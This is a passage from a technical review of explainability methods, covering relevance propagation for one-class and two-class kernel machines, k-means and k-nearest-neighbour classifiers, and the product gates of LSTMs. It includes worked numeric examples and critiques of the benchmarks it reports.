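Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon justify their constants in two ways. First, if one support vector is much closer than the rest, its $p_j$ is near 1 and its $\varepsilon_j$ is near 0. Second, $p_j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ don't change when all the $h_j$ shift by the same amount, as they do when the pooling step moves to its root.

But the second step doesn't follow that path. Moving from $x$ towards $u_j$ shortens the distance to $u_j$ more than the distances to the other support vectors. In the example, the first support vector's $p_j$ rises from 0.5 to 0.88 between (3, 1) and (0, 0). The relevance model is zero at (0, 0), while the true relevance there is 0.50. Treating $p_j$ as constant is a form of the constant-factor assumption used for deep networks. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory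 Structures* (2025), which studies related models, also treats similar weights as locally constant for two-class machines.

The second step can also lose relevance. If $D_j$ is positive, the relevance model never reaches zero, and the part equal to $D_j$ stays at the support vector. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon acknowledge that the explanation is then not conservative. They present this as one case among three, but for the Gaussian kernel it arises for almost every input. Substituting the definitions gives

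$$D_j = p_j\left(o - \frac{\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The score $o$ is a kind of average of the scaled squared distances, so it exceeds the smallest of them unless all are equal. The nearest support vector then has a positive $D_j$. The input (3, 1) conserves relevance only because it is equally far from both support vectors. Moving it to (3, 0) changes this:

| Input | Outlier score | Relevance of (0, 0) | Relevance of (0, 2) | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Lost |
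|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 5.07 | 4.46 | 0.60 | 4.38 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

About a tenth of the score disappears. The relevance of $x_2$ also falls from 0.50 to 0.19, even though the change in $x_2$ makes the input slightly more anomalous.

The bracket in the formula for $D_j$ is at most $-\log\alpha_j$. This bound is 0.7 for a weight of one half and 6.9 for a weight of one thousandth, and it doesn't grow with distance. So the loss matters most for borderline cases and hardly at all for extreme outliers. With the t-Student kernel, $D_j$ is always positive. For $a = 1$ and $q = 2$, the input (3, 1) has an outlier score of 22, of which the first feature receives 18 and the second receives 2.

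### Two panels and a known cause

To check explanations against a known cause, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon built images from two MNIST-sized panels placed side by side. A normal image had a particular digit on the left, such as a 0, and a blank panel on the right. They trained a separate Gaussian one-class SVM on normal images for each of the ten digits, then tested three kinds of input. Normal images should have no relevance anywhere. If a different digit appears on the right, all relevance should fall there. If the left digit is also wrong, relevance should fall on both sides.

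The SVM was compared with a normal distribution fitted to each pixel independently. The distribution's negative log-likelihood is a constant plus one term per pixel, the squared difference from the mean divided by twice the variance, so it needs no special explanation method. Both approaches handled outliers that had an extra digit on the right, and both assigned a little relevance to normal images. When both panels were wrong, the SVM's explanation covered both, but the normal distribution's explanation largely ignored the left one.

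This result is weaker evidence about explanation methods than it seems. The right panel is blank in all the training images, so its pixels hardly vary and any ink there adds an enormous term to the normal distribution's outlier score. The left panel varies a lot, so a wrong digit there adds little. The normal distribution's heatmap correctly shows that the model gives the left panel little weight. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon also trace the failure to the model's distortion of distances, which their definition of outlierness rules out. The test does show that, for the SVM, relevance falls on the correct panels when the cause is known. A comparison with a different explanation of the same SVM would have been more informative.

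### Flipping differences instead of pixels

The researchers made that comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They cut the photographs into more than 31 million overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels and trained one-class SVMs with several kernels on 30,000 random patches. They then scored each image by adding up the outlier scores of its patches.

Ordinary pixel-flipping doesn't work for outlier scores because overwriting a pixel with grey or noise can make an image more anomalous, so a falling score is no longer evidence that the pixel mattered. The redesigned test uses a table of differences, $x_i - u_{ij}$, with a row for each feature and a column for each support vector. It removes a feature by setting its row to zero. Once every row is zero, the input no longer deviates from any support vector and must count as an inlier.

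There were five baselines:

- sensitivity analysis,
- the squared difference from the nearest support vector,
- the squared difference from the weighted average of the support vectors,
- a Sobel filter, which detects edges and knows nothing about the model, and
- a random order.

The outlier score fell fastest with DTD for all the kernels. The average, the Sobel filter and the random order did poorly. In the additional results, the nearest-support-vector baseline came close to DTD for the exponential kernels, the family that includes the Gaussian. That baseline assigns everything to the nearest support vector, while DTD assigns most of it there, so the baseline's heatmap can change abruptly when a small change in the input makes another support vector the nearest.

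The test favours DTD by construction, however. In the earlier example, removing $x_1$ lowers the score from 5 to 0.5, and then removing $x_2$ lowers it to 0. These drops of 4.5 and 0.5 match the relevances. But no input could produce the second drop, because $x_2$ would have to equal 0 and 2 at once, and we saw that no actual change to $x_2$ lowers the score. In general, when one support vector dominates, the score in this space is roughly a sum of squared differences from it, so the best order of removal is from the largest square to the smallest. DTD ranks features by nearly the same quantity. The experiment is decent evidence that the gradient is a poor guide to the size of an outlier score, but weaker evidence that the top-ranked pixels are the ones someone would have to change to make the image normal.

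### Rare words and missing words

The text example used comments from the Detox dataset, in which up to ten annotators marked each comment as neutral or a personal attack. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon trained the machine on comments that every annotator considered neutral. Each feature recorded whether a comment contained a particular word stem.

One test comment opened with a sarcastic "Fantastic!" and then complained about another idiot who can't spell. "Fantastic" received the most relevance, ahead of "idiot". The researchers point out that the word seldom occurs in neutral comments, and that the machine can't have recognized the irony. Words that were missing from the comment also received relevance, above all "the", "to", "and" and "of".

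Both results follow from the squared differences. When features are 0 or 1, a word gets relevance from each support vector that differs from the comment in that word. A word in the comment therefore scores highly if few neutral comments contain it, and an absent word scores highly if most contain it. A linear model of the words couldn't give an absent word any relevance, although a moderator might not find it very useful to know that a comment lacks "the".

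### Right alarms for the wrong reasons

Explanations of this kind have since revealed problems in the detectors. Kauffmann and his co-authors named these problems after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the gestures of the people around it.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues compared three detectors: a kernel density estimator, an autoencoder (a network that flags what it can't reconstruct) and a deep one-class network. The density estimator has the same form as $g$, with equal weights on all training examples, so the soft-minimum rule applies to it directly. They tested the detectors on corrupted MNIST digits and on MVTec, which contains photographs of industrial products in which annotators had outlined the defects. For each product, they subtracted the cosine similarity between heatmap and outline from the detection accuracy (area under the ROC curve), both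 in per cent. A large gap suggests that the detector is accurate for the wrong reason.

On photographs of wood, the density estimator had an accuracy of 94.7 and a gap of 62.6. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the grain, although the defects were small holes. The deep network's largest gap was 76.0, on toothbrushes.

These gaps need careful interpretation because cosine similarity heavily penalizes incomplete heatmaps. Relevance spread evenly over a quarter of a defect, and nowhere else, would score only 50. A gap could also come from either a bad detector or a bad explanation. For the density estimator, there is a separate reason to suspect the detector. In high-dimensional data, the distances from an input to the training examples become nearly equal, so the soft minimum becomes an average, and the score becomes the squared distance from the mean image plus a constant. Such a detector would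 respond to wood grain whatever method explained it, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a detector called D2Neighbors, which scores an image by a soft minimum over its squared distances to defect-free images. Its average F1 score (which combines missed defects and false alarms) on five MVTec products was surprisingly high, at 0.92. They divided the outlier score among the training images by the same rule as above, and then among pixels and spatial frequencies. Much of the relevance was on the defects, but a good deal came from the background, mostly from high frequencies, meaning fine pixel-to-pixel variation.

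If the detector relies on fine variation, smoothing the images should harm it. When the researchers switched to a better resizing method, whose antialiasing removes such variation, the F1 score of D2Neighbors fell to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, a stronger detector that compares features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Adding a blur layer at the input brought D2Neighbors back to 0.93 and PatchCore to 0.96 under the new resizing. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon had already noticed in 2018 that their method was sensitive to aliasing, so they antialiased their large test pictures.

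This is better evidence than heatmaps judged by eye, because the explanation indicated a failure that then occurred. However, the explanation depends little on Taylor expansions. A squared distance is exactly the sum of squared differences over frequency components, just as it is over pixels, so only the weighting of the training images came from the soft-minimum rule.

### Other ways to explain an anomaly

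Some researchers prefer to build detectors that need no separate explanation. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, scores a point by how far it sticks out along many directions in feature space, and uses those directions as the explanation. Diop reports that these explanations are more accurate and faithful than those from SHAP and LIME, which query a detector thousands of times per point, and from ECOD, a detector that scores each feature separately. None of these three uses the structure of a kernel machine as DTD does, so the comparison doesn't show whether Diop's approach is better than DTD.

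Dividing an anomaly score over the features does not guarantee that the features with the largest shares locate the fault, and few benchmarks test whether they do. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) built one in *Detect, Explain, Interpret* by deliberately causing disk, server and software failures in a storage system while recording 171 measurements. They rank the measurements by their contribution to a detector's anomaly score and compare this ranking with labels that mark only the targeted components. A server failure disturbs measurements across the whole system, so a detector that assigns relevance to all of them may describe the anomaly correctly but miss its cause.

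## How can the decision of a two-class kernel classifier be explained?

A two-class support vector machine compares an input with two sets of examples, rather than one as in a one-class machine. An explanation has to assign each feature a share of the difference between the input's weighted similarities to the two sets.

### Kernels that are sums over features

Bach and colleagues solved an easy case in 2015. They call a kernel sum-decomposable if it is a sum of kernels that each depend on one feature:

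$$k(x, x') = \sum_d k^{(d)}(x_d, x'_d).$$

Putting this into the score and summing over the support vectors first gives each feature its own term,

$$R_d = \frac{b}{V} + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k^{(d)}(x_{i,d}, x_d),$$

where $V$ is the number of features, so the bias is spread evenly. The relevances add up to $f(x)$ exactly, and no Taylor expansion is needed.

The histogram intersection kernel, $\sum_d \min(x_d, x'_d)$, is of this kind. It suits older image classifiers that describe a picture by counting "visual words", or typical small patches. Suppose the positive support vector has counts (3, 1), the negative one has (1, 3), both have weight 1, and there is no bias. An input with counts (2, 1) has a similarity of 3 to the positive vector and 2 to the negative one, so its score is 1. The first word contributes $2 - 1 = 1$ to the score and the second $1 - 1 = 0$. To make a heatmap, Bach and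 colleagues then pass each word's relevance to the patches that produced it, and divide each patch's relevance equally among its pixels.

These models can be decomposed exactly because their score is a sum of curves, one for each feature. This restriction also prevents them from learning that one feature matters only when another is present. A Gaussian kernel can capture such interactions because it multiplies one factor per feature instead of adding them.

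For Gaussian and other differentiable kernels, Bach and colleagues instead used a Taylor expansion of the whole score at a root. They suggested looking for the root on a line between the input and an example that the machine assigns to the other class. They tested the expansion on a polygon detector with an exponential $\chi^2$ kernel, trained on image tiles labelled only as a whole. The heatmaps were positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere. For photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, they used the exact formula.

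Relevances from a first-order Taylor expansion at the nearest root can sum to much more than the classifier's score. For example, take a Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2)$ with a positive support vector at (2, 2) and a negative one at (0, 1), both with weight 1. The input (3, 1) is at squared distances of 2 and 9 from them, so its score is $e^{-2} - e^{-9}$, or about 0.135. The nearest root is (1.6, 0.3). Expanding there gives the two input features relevances of about 0.27 and 0.07, which sum to about 0.33, more than twice the score.

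Gradient × input does worse, assigning −0.81 to $x_1$ and 0.27 to $x_2$. The machine chooses the positive class because of $x_1$, which is 3 for the input, 2 for the positive support vector and 0 for the negative one. Yet $x_1$ gets negative relevance because the input lies beyond the positive support vector, so raising $x_1$ further would reduce the similarity to it. The gradient points to the nearest peak of the score, which may have nothing to do with the decision.

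Yet the machine simply assigns each input to the class of the closer support vector, so its decision boundary is a straight line even though its score is a curved function of the input.

### Differences of squared distances

The trick that removes the curvature came from clustering. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, wanted to explain why an algorithm assigns a data point to one cluster and not another, and in doing so coined the word "neuralized". In the simplest algorithm, k-means, each cluster has a centre $\mu_k$ and each point belongs to the nearest centre. The evidence for cluster $c$ over a competitor $k$ is the difference of the squared distances:

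$$h_k = \lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert x-\mu_c\rVert^2 = 2(\mu_c-\mu_k)^\top x + \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 .$$

Both squared distances contain $\lVert x \rVert^2$, which cancels, so $h_k$ is linear in the input. The point belongs to cluster $c$ exactly when the smallest $h_k$ is positive. K-means is therefore a layer of linear units followed by a minimum.

To explain an assignment, Kauffmann and colleagues divide the minimum among the competitors, giving the closest ones the largest shares. A stiffness parameter controls how unequal the shares are. They then divide each competitor's share among the features by comparing the input with the midpoint between the two centres. If the two support vectors above are the centres of two clusters, then $h = 4x_1 + 2x_2 - 7$, which is 7 at the input (3, 1). The midpoint is (1, 1.5), so $x_1$ receives $4(3-1) = 8$ and $x_2$ receives $2(1-1.5)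 = -1$. The relevance of $x_2$ is negative because the input has the same $x_2$ as the other centre. For two clusters, Kauffmann and colleagues prove that these relevances are the Shapley values of $h$ when an absent feature takes its value from the midpoint.

Clusters built with a Gaussian kernel are harder. Each one is represented by several support vectors, and its distance from the input is a soft minimum over the distances to them, as in the outlier network. The obvious network computes these cluster distances and then subtracts them. Kauffmann and colleagues call it naive because its first layer is quadratic and its units don't correspond to fixed directions in the input space. Their improved network does the subtraction first, using a linear unit for each pair of one support vector from the cluster and one from a competitor, and then pools the results. The number of units grows with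 the square of the number of support vectors, so they recommend about ten support vectors per cluster.

The 2021 revision tested the method by adding features in order of relevance and recording whether the point stayed in its cluster. The method had the best score for 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. A baseline that squares each feature, without using the model, was often close behind and won on two of the datasets. In a pixel-flipping test in the 2019 version, the method beat two gradient-based baselines but lost to two others, which had an advantage because they took their reference point from the test itself.

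Kauffmann and colleagues also used the explanations to judge a clustering of newsgroup messages. The clusters agreed poorly with the true newsgroups, with an adjusted Rand index of 32% (100% is perfect agreement, and a random grouping scores about zero). But one cluster contained a message from a Windows group and another from a group for second-hand sales, and the highlighted words in both concerned versions of software. Kauffmann and colleagues take this as support for the clusters, which is fair for those messages, but a few chosen examples can't show how sensible the rest of the clustering is.

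### One linear unit per pair of support vectors

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) brought this network to classifiers in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*. Let $i$ run over the positive support vectors $u_i$ and $j$ over the negative ones $v_j$. The kernel is $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2)$, where a larger $\gamma$ means a narrower kernel and a more nonlinear model (it has nothing to do with the gamma rule). Leave out the bias for now, and give every support vector a distance that takes its weight into account:

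$$d_i = \lVert x-u_i\rVert^2 - \tfrac1\gamma\log\alpha_i, \qquad d_j = \lVert x-v_j\rVert^2 - \tfrac1\gamma\log\alpha_j .$$

With this definition, $e^{-\gamma d_i}$ is exactly what support vector $i$ adds to the positive side of the score. The first layer of the network has one unit per pair, which computes the difference $d_j - d_i$. As in clustering, the squares cancel:

$$z_{ij} = d_j - d_i = (x-m_{ij})^\top w_{ij} + \tfrac1\gamma\log\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j}, \qquad w_{ij} = 2(u_i-v_j),\quad m_{ij} = \tfrac12(u_i+v_j).$$

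The next layer takes a smooth maximum over the positive support vectors, and the last layer a smooth minimum over the negative ones:

$$h_j = \tfrac1\gamma\log\sum_i e^{\gamma z_{ij}}, \qquad g = -\tfrac1\gamma\log\sum_j e^{-\gamma h_j}.$$

In words, the input is positive if, for every negative support vector, some positive one is closer.

To see what $g$ amounts to, write $P = \sum_i e^{-\gamma d_i}$ for the total positive evidence and $N = \sum_j e^{-\gamma d_j}$ for the total negative evidence, so that the original score is $f = P - N$. Since $z_{ij} = d_j - d_i$, the term $d_j$ comes out of the smooth maximum, and $h_j = d_j + \frac1\gamma\log P$. Putting this into the smooth minimum gives

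$$g(x) = \frac1\gamma\log\frac{P}{N}.$$

This is positive exactly when $P > N$, so $g$ and $f$ always give the same decision. But they can rank inputs differently by how certain that decision is. In the example with $\gamma = 1$, the positive support vector (2, 2) has $f = 0.993$ and $g = 5$, while the input (3, 1), which lies beyond it, has a lower $f$ of 0.135 but a higher $g$ of 7. An explanation of $g$ therefore explains which class the machine chose, not how high its original score $f$ was.

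A positive bias $\theta$ adds to the positive evidence, and the absolute value of a negative bias adds to the negative evidence. The bias has no location, so the squares no longer cancel in pairs that include it. Bley and colleagues solve this by treating the bias as a "virtual" support vector located at the input.

### From pairs to features

The backward pass first divides $g$ among the pairs:

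$$R_{ij} = p_i\, p_j\, g(x), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta d_i}}{\sum_{i'} e^{-\beta d_{i'}}}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{-\beta d_j}}{\sum_{j'} e^{-\beta d_{j'}}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the stiffness (again unrelated to the alpha-beta rule). If it is large, the nearest pair receives all the relevance, and if it is zero, all pairs receive equal amounts. At $\beta = \gamma$, each support vector receives relevance in proportion to its share of the evidence for its class. The outlier network divides its score in the same way.

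For the next step, Bley and colleagues use a relevance model that holds $p_i$ and $p_j$ constant, as in the outlier network, and replaces $g$ with $z_{ij}$, which is linear. Then they expand at a reference point on the segment from the origin to the midpoint, at $\eta\, m_{ij}$ with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Adding up the pairs gives feature $r$ the relevance

$$R_r = \sum_i\sum_j p_i\, p_j\, w_{ij,r}\,(x_r - \eta\, m_{ij,r}).$$

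In the example there is only one pair, so $p_i = p_j = 1$ and the relevance model is exact. The choice of $\eta$ still matters:

| $\eta$ | Reference point | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.75) | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | (1, 1.5) | 8 | −1 | 7 |

The relevance of $x_2$ changes sign at $\eta = 2/3$. Only the last row sums to $g$, because only the midpoint is a root. The sums of the other rows include a difference between the reference point and the boundary that is unrelated to the input. With $\eta = 0$ the reference point is the origin, which was the average training example in the experiments because the researchers had centred the data.

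Even $\eta = 1$ doesn't guarantee conservation when there are several support vectors. If two positive support vectors with weight 1 are equally far from the input, they provide twice the evidence of one, which raises $g$ by $(\log 2)/\gamma$. But each $z_{ij}$ involves only one pair, so the relevances don't include this amount. The relevance model is most accurate when one pair dominates, or when the support vectors within each class are close together and the classes are far apart.

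At first sight this method has the same quadratic cost as the clustering network. A machine with 100 support vectors per class has 10,000 pairs. But $p_i$ doesn't depend on $j$, so the double sum separates into single sums at both ends of the range of $\eta$:

$$R_r^{(\eta=0)} = 2x_r\Big(\sum_i p_i u_{i,r} - \sum_j p_j v_{j,r}\Big),$$

$$R_r^{(\eta=1)} = \sum_j p_j (x_r-v_{j,r})^2 - \sum_i p_i (x_r-u_{i,r})^2 .$$

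Every other $\eta$ gives a weighted average of these two results. Computing both takes two passes over the 200 support vectors, about as long as evaluating the classifier twice.

The formula for $\eta = 1$ is also the easiest to interpret. A feature supports the positive class if, in that feature, the input differs more from the negative support vectors than from the positive ones. If a positive bias outweighs all the positive support vectors, the virtual support vector dominates and the second sum vanishes, because the input doesn't differ from itself. Only the squared differences from the negative examples remain, and these are the same quantities that explain an outlier. This makes sense, since such a machine classifies the input as positive only because it is unlike the negative examples.

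### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier (KNN) finds the $k$ training examples closest to the input and takes a majority vote. Its score is a whole number that changes only when a neighbour enters or leaves the set, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient-based explanations are useless.

Bley and colleagues restate the vote as a comparison of distances. Let $k$ be odd and $q = (k+1)/2$, the number of votes needed to win. With $k = 3$, the positive class wins if at least two of the three nearest examples are positive. This happens exactly when the second-nearest positive example is closer than the second-nearest negative one. In general,

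$$g(x) = \lVert x - v_{(q)}\rVert^2 - \lVert x - u_{(q)}\rVert^2,$$

where $u_{(q)}$ and $v_{(q)}$ are the $q$-th nearest examples of each class. The network computes this with the same linear units as before, but takes the $q$-th largest and $q$-th smallest values in place of the smooth maximum and minimum. Unlike the vote, $g$ is continuous.

Only one pair determines $g$, but dividing the relevance among several pairs gives a smoother explanation. The rule spreads it equally over all neighbours ranked from $q - \kappa$ to $q + \kappa$ in each class. The recommended setting is $\kappa = (k-1)/2$, which makes this range run from 1 to $k$. The explanation therefore uses the $k$ nearest examples of each class, $2k$ in total, although only $k of them vote.

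### Eleven datasets

Bley and colleagues tested LRP-SVM and LRP-KNN on 11 two-class problems. Most used tables with 6 to 49 features, such as measurements of raisins or concrete, and two used medical images with 784 pixels. They used a version of pixel-flipping that replaces each removed feature with a value that is plausible given the remaining features. At each step, they recorded +1 if the classifier still made its original decision and −1 if not. The average of these values is the area under the flipping curve, which lies between −1 and 1. A lower area indicates a better explanation.

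For the SVMs there were five baselines: gradient × input, integrated gradients with 10 steps, sensitivity analysis, occlusion (which sets one feature at a time to its mean) and SHAP, which here estimated Shapley values from 10 random orders of removal. Only occlusion and SHAP apply to KNN. LRP-SVM came first on six datasets and second on two. LRP-KNN came first on nine. These are some of the largest wins and losses:

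| Dataset | LRP-SVM | Best baseline | LRP-KNN | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 0.040 | 0.185, occlusion | 0.267 | 0.718, occlusion |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.354 | 0.494, occlusion | 0.189 | 0.850, SHAP |
| Diabetes Risk | 0.234 | 0.318, occlusion | 0.278 | 0.413, SHAP |
| Wine Quality | 0.277 | 0.326, SHAP | 0.393 | 0.426, SHAP |
| Catalyst | −0.116 | −0.186, occlusion | 0.369 | 0.487, SHAP |
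| Car Evaluation | 0.058 | 0.023, SHAP | 0.111 | 0.067, SHAP |
| Rice | 0.696 | 0.647, sensitivity | 0.683 | 0.661, SHAP |

The advantage is greatest for KNN on images. Changing one or a few pixels rarely changes the vote, so occlusion and SHAP mostly measure no effect, while LRP-KNN uses distances, which depend on every pixel. Two of LRP-SVM's six first places, on Breast Cancer and Concrete, mean little because its lead is smaller than the standard deviation. On Breast Cancer, the SVM was almost linear ($\gamma = 0.01$), and four baselines tied at 0.505, against 0.503 for LRP-SVM.

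The choice of measure also helps LRP. The measure records only the class, and LRP explains $g$, which measures how far the decision is from changing. The baselines for the SVM explain $f$, whose size the test ignores. The test is reasonable if the user wants to know why the machine chose a class, but it doesn't show that LRP would explain the score better.

The researchers chose $\eta$ and $\beta$ by experiment. They generated 130 artificial datasets with 20 features each, tried different settings, and turned the best ones into simple formulas. For SVMs, $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, and $\eta$ rises from 0 for nearly linear models to 1 for very nonlinear ones. For KNN, $\eta$ is 0.8. The researchers used none of the 11 test datasets for this tuning. But the tuning minimized the area under the flipping curve, the same measure used in the comparison, and the baselines were not tuned this way, though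 integrated gradients also has a reference point that one could tune.

In an ablation to separate the two parts of the method, Bley and colleagues applied gradient × input to $f$, then to $g$, and then switched to the full LRP rule. Replacing $f$ with $g$ improved the result on all 11 datasets, and the LRP rule improved it further, with the largest gains at high $\gamma$. Their supplement shows that at $\beta = \gamma$, the LRP rule with $\eta = 0$ is identical to gradient × input on $g$, so the last step of the ablation changes only the reference point. Rewriting the model therefore gives a large part of the benefit, and the rest comes from $\eta$, which the theory leaves open and the researchers chose by experiment.

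### Exact Shapley values for the original score

The SHAP baseline was weak, especially for images, because it averaged each pixel's effect over only ten orderings. Exact Shapley values were long impractical to compute, but *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) makes them practical for Gaussian kernels. A Gaussian kernel is a product with one factor per feature, and the method removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1. The sum over all subsets of features then reduces to a recursion, whose computing time grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially.

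For the example machine at (3, 1), the Shapley values are 0.57 for $x_1$ and −0.43 for $x_2$, which sum to the score of 0.135. Their signs match those from LRP-SVM at $\eta = 1$. Setting a factor to 1 treats the input as if it matched every support vector in that feature. No real input can do this if the support vectors differ in that feature, so the Shapley values also depend on an artificial reference.

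Mohammadi and colleagues also measured sampling error. With 50 features, the relative errors of all the features added up to more than 9 with 200 sampled subsets and about 0.05 with 100,000. Their estimator differs from the one in the SHAP baseline, but the result suggests that ten orders are far too few for 784 pixels. Running exact Shapley values through the same flipping test would show how much of LRP-SVM's lead is due to sampling error.

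Speed is also a weaker argument for LRP than it used to be. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes near-exact values for the same definition of removal in 0.3 seconds on an ordinary processor for a regression model with 5,000 features. For SVMs that classify texts with as many features, it takes 1.5 to 24 seconds per text. LRP-SVM still needs much less computation, with only two evaluations, which matters when explaining a whole dataset.

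### Wine and molecules

Bley and colleagues explained SVM predictions for 4,894 Portuguese white wines, each with chemical measurements and a quality rating from blind tasters. They trained a nearly linear SVM and a more flexible one to separate wines rated above 5 from the rest, then plotted each feature's relevance against its value. In the more flexible SVM, moderate amounts of sugar counted in a wine's favour when chloride was low, but more sugar always counted against it when chloride was high. The researchers suggest that sugar may strengthen the salty taste. The plots describe what the SVM learned, and a tasting experiment would be needed to test that explanation.

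They also explained predictions of the dipole moment of molecules, which measures how unevenly electric charge is distributed. The model was kernel ridge regression, whose formula resembles that of an SVM, except that positive and negative coefficients take the place of the two classes. They trained it separately on two descriptions of the same molecules. In both cases, oxygen atoms at the edge of the molecule received high relevance, which is consistent with oxygen attracting electrons. The model relied on long distances between atoms with one description and on short distances with the other.

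The method suits regression less well than classification. The network keeps the sign of the score, but the size of a dipole moment is never negative, so for uncentred data the sign gives no information about the molecule. It would be more useful to explain why the prediction exceeds some value $t$. The user can do this by subtracting $t$ from the score as a bias, but must then choose $t$, and the explanation of the same prediction can change with that choice.

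## How does relevance pass through the gates of an LSTM?

A kernel machine has to be rewritten as a neural network before layer-wise relevance propagation can explain its predictions. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is already a neural network, but some of its neurons multiply the outputs of two others, and none of the rules so far covers how to divide the relevance of a product between its two factors.

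### One time step

An LSTM carries two vectors from each step of a sequence to the next: the cell state $c_t$, which is its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which is its output at that step. At step $t$ it takes in a vector $x_t$ (for text, the embedding of a word, which is a list of numbers that represents it) and computes

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i), \qquad f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o),$$

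$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g),$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ hold the learned weights, and the vectors $b$ hold the biases. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$. Its values lie between 0 and 1, and those of tanh lie between −1 and 1. Both states start at zero.

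The candidate input $g_t$ is the new content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state. The classifier in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) has two LSTMs, one reading the sentence forwards and the other backwards, and a linear layer that turns their last hidden states into scores for five classes, from very negative to very positive. In each LSTM, all the vectors above have 60 entries.

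Unfolding an LSTM in time means writing out one copy of its equations for each step, all with the same weights. For a ten-word sentence, this gives an ordinary network without loops, ten copies deep. Relevance can pass back through this network from the last hidden state to every word, and a word's relevance is the sum of the relevance assigned to the entries of its embedding.

The unfolded network has two kinds of connection, weighted sums and products of two neurons. The epsilon rule applies to the weighted sums, which occur inside the gates, in the candidate input and in the cell state, where two terms are added with a weight of 1 each. An activation function such as tanh has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. Each time step has three products: $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, $i_t \odot g_t$ and $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$. In each product, one factor is a gate and the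 other is the signal it lets through.

### Why a product is difficult

Suppose a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 0.8, giving an output of 0.4. The derivative with respect to the gate is 0.8, so gradient × input assigns the gate a relevance of $0.8 \cdot 0.5 = 0.4$. The derivative with respect to the signal is 0.5, so the signal also gets $0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4$. Together they receive 0.8, twice the output.

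The excess grows in long sequences. Content that entered the cell $k$ steps before the end has passed through one input gate and $k$ forget gates, and this method would credit its full contribution to each of those gates as well as to the content itself. An earlier comparison of gradient-based attribution methods applied LRP to LSTMs using plain gradients at the products. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) object that this violates conservation and consider the comparison's results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

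The 2017 paper on sentiment proposes a very simple rule:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}} .$$

The gate's value affects the relevance one layer higher up, where it determines how much the candidate input contributes to the cell state. Say a cell state of 1.0 is the sum of 0.6 from the old cell state and $0.5 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4$ from the candidate input, where 0.5 is the input gate. The candidate then receives 40% of the relevance. With an input gate of 0.25, it would have added only 0.2 to a total of 0.8 and received 25%. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) describe the same rule by treating each gate as a weight that changes from one time step to the next. Gates therefore receive no relevance, because LRP never assigns relevance to weights.

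### Three rival rules

Other researchers let the gate have a share. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, a method for reinforcement learning with delayed rewards, considered dividing the relevance equally or in proportion to the two values. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, a book chapter, compare these two with the rule from 2017, which they call LRP-all, and add a variant that uses absolute values. The table applies all four to a gate of 0.5, with the relevance of the product equal to its value:

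| Rule | Gate's share | Signal 0.8: gate, signal | Signal −0.8: gate, signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | none | 0, 0.40 | 0, −0.40 |
| LRP-prop | gate / (gate + signal) | 0.15, 0.25 | 0.67, −1.07 |
| LRP-abs | gate / (gate + \|signal\|) | 0.15, 0.25 | −0.15, −0.25 |
| LRP-half | one half | 0.20, 0.20 | −0.20, −0.20 |

All four rules conserve relevance, but the proportional rule's denominator is zero when the signal equals minus the gate. With a gate of 0.5 and a signal of −0.49, the product is −0.245, and the rule assigns about −12 to the gate and about 12 to the signal. For the sentiment classifier, Arras and colleagues had to raise this rule's stabilizer to 0.2 to keep it numerically stable, while 0.001 was enough for the others.

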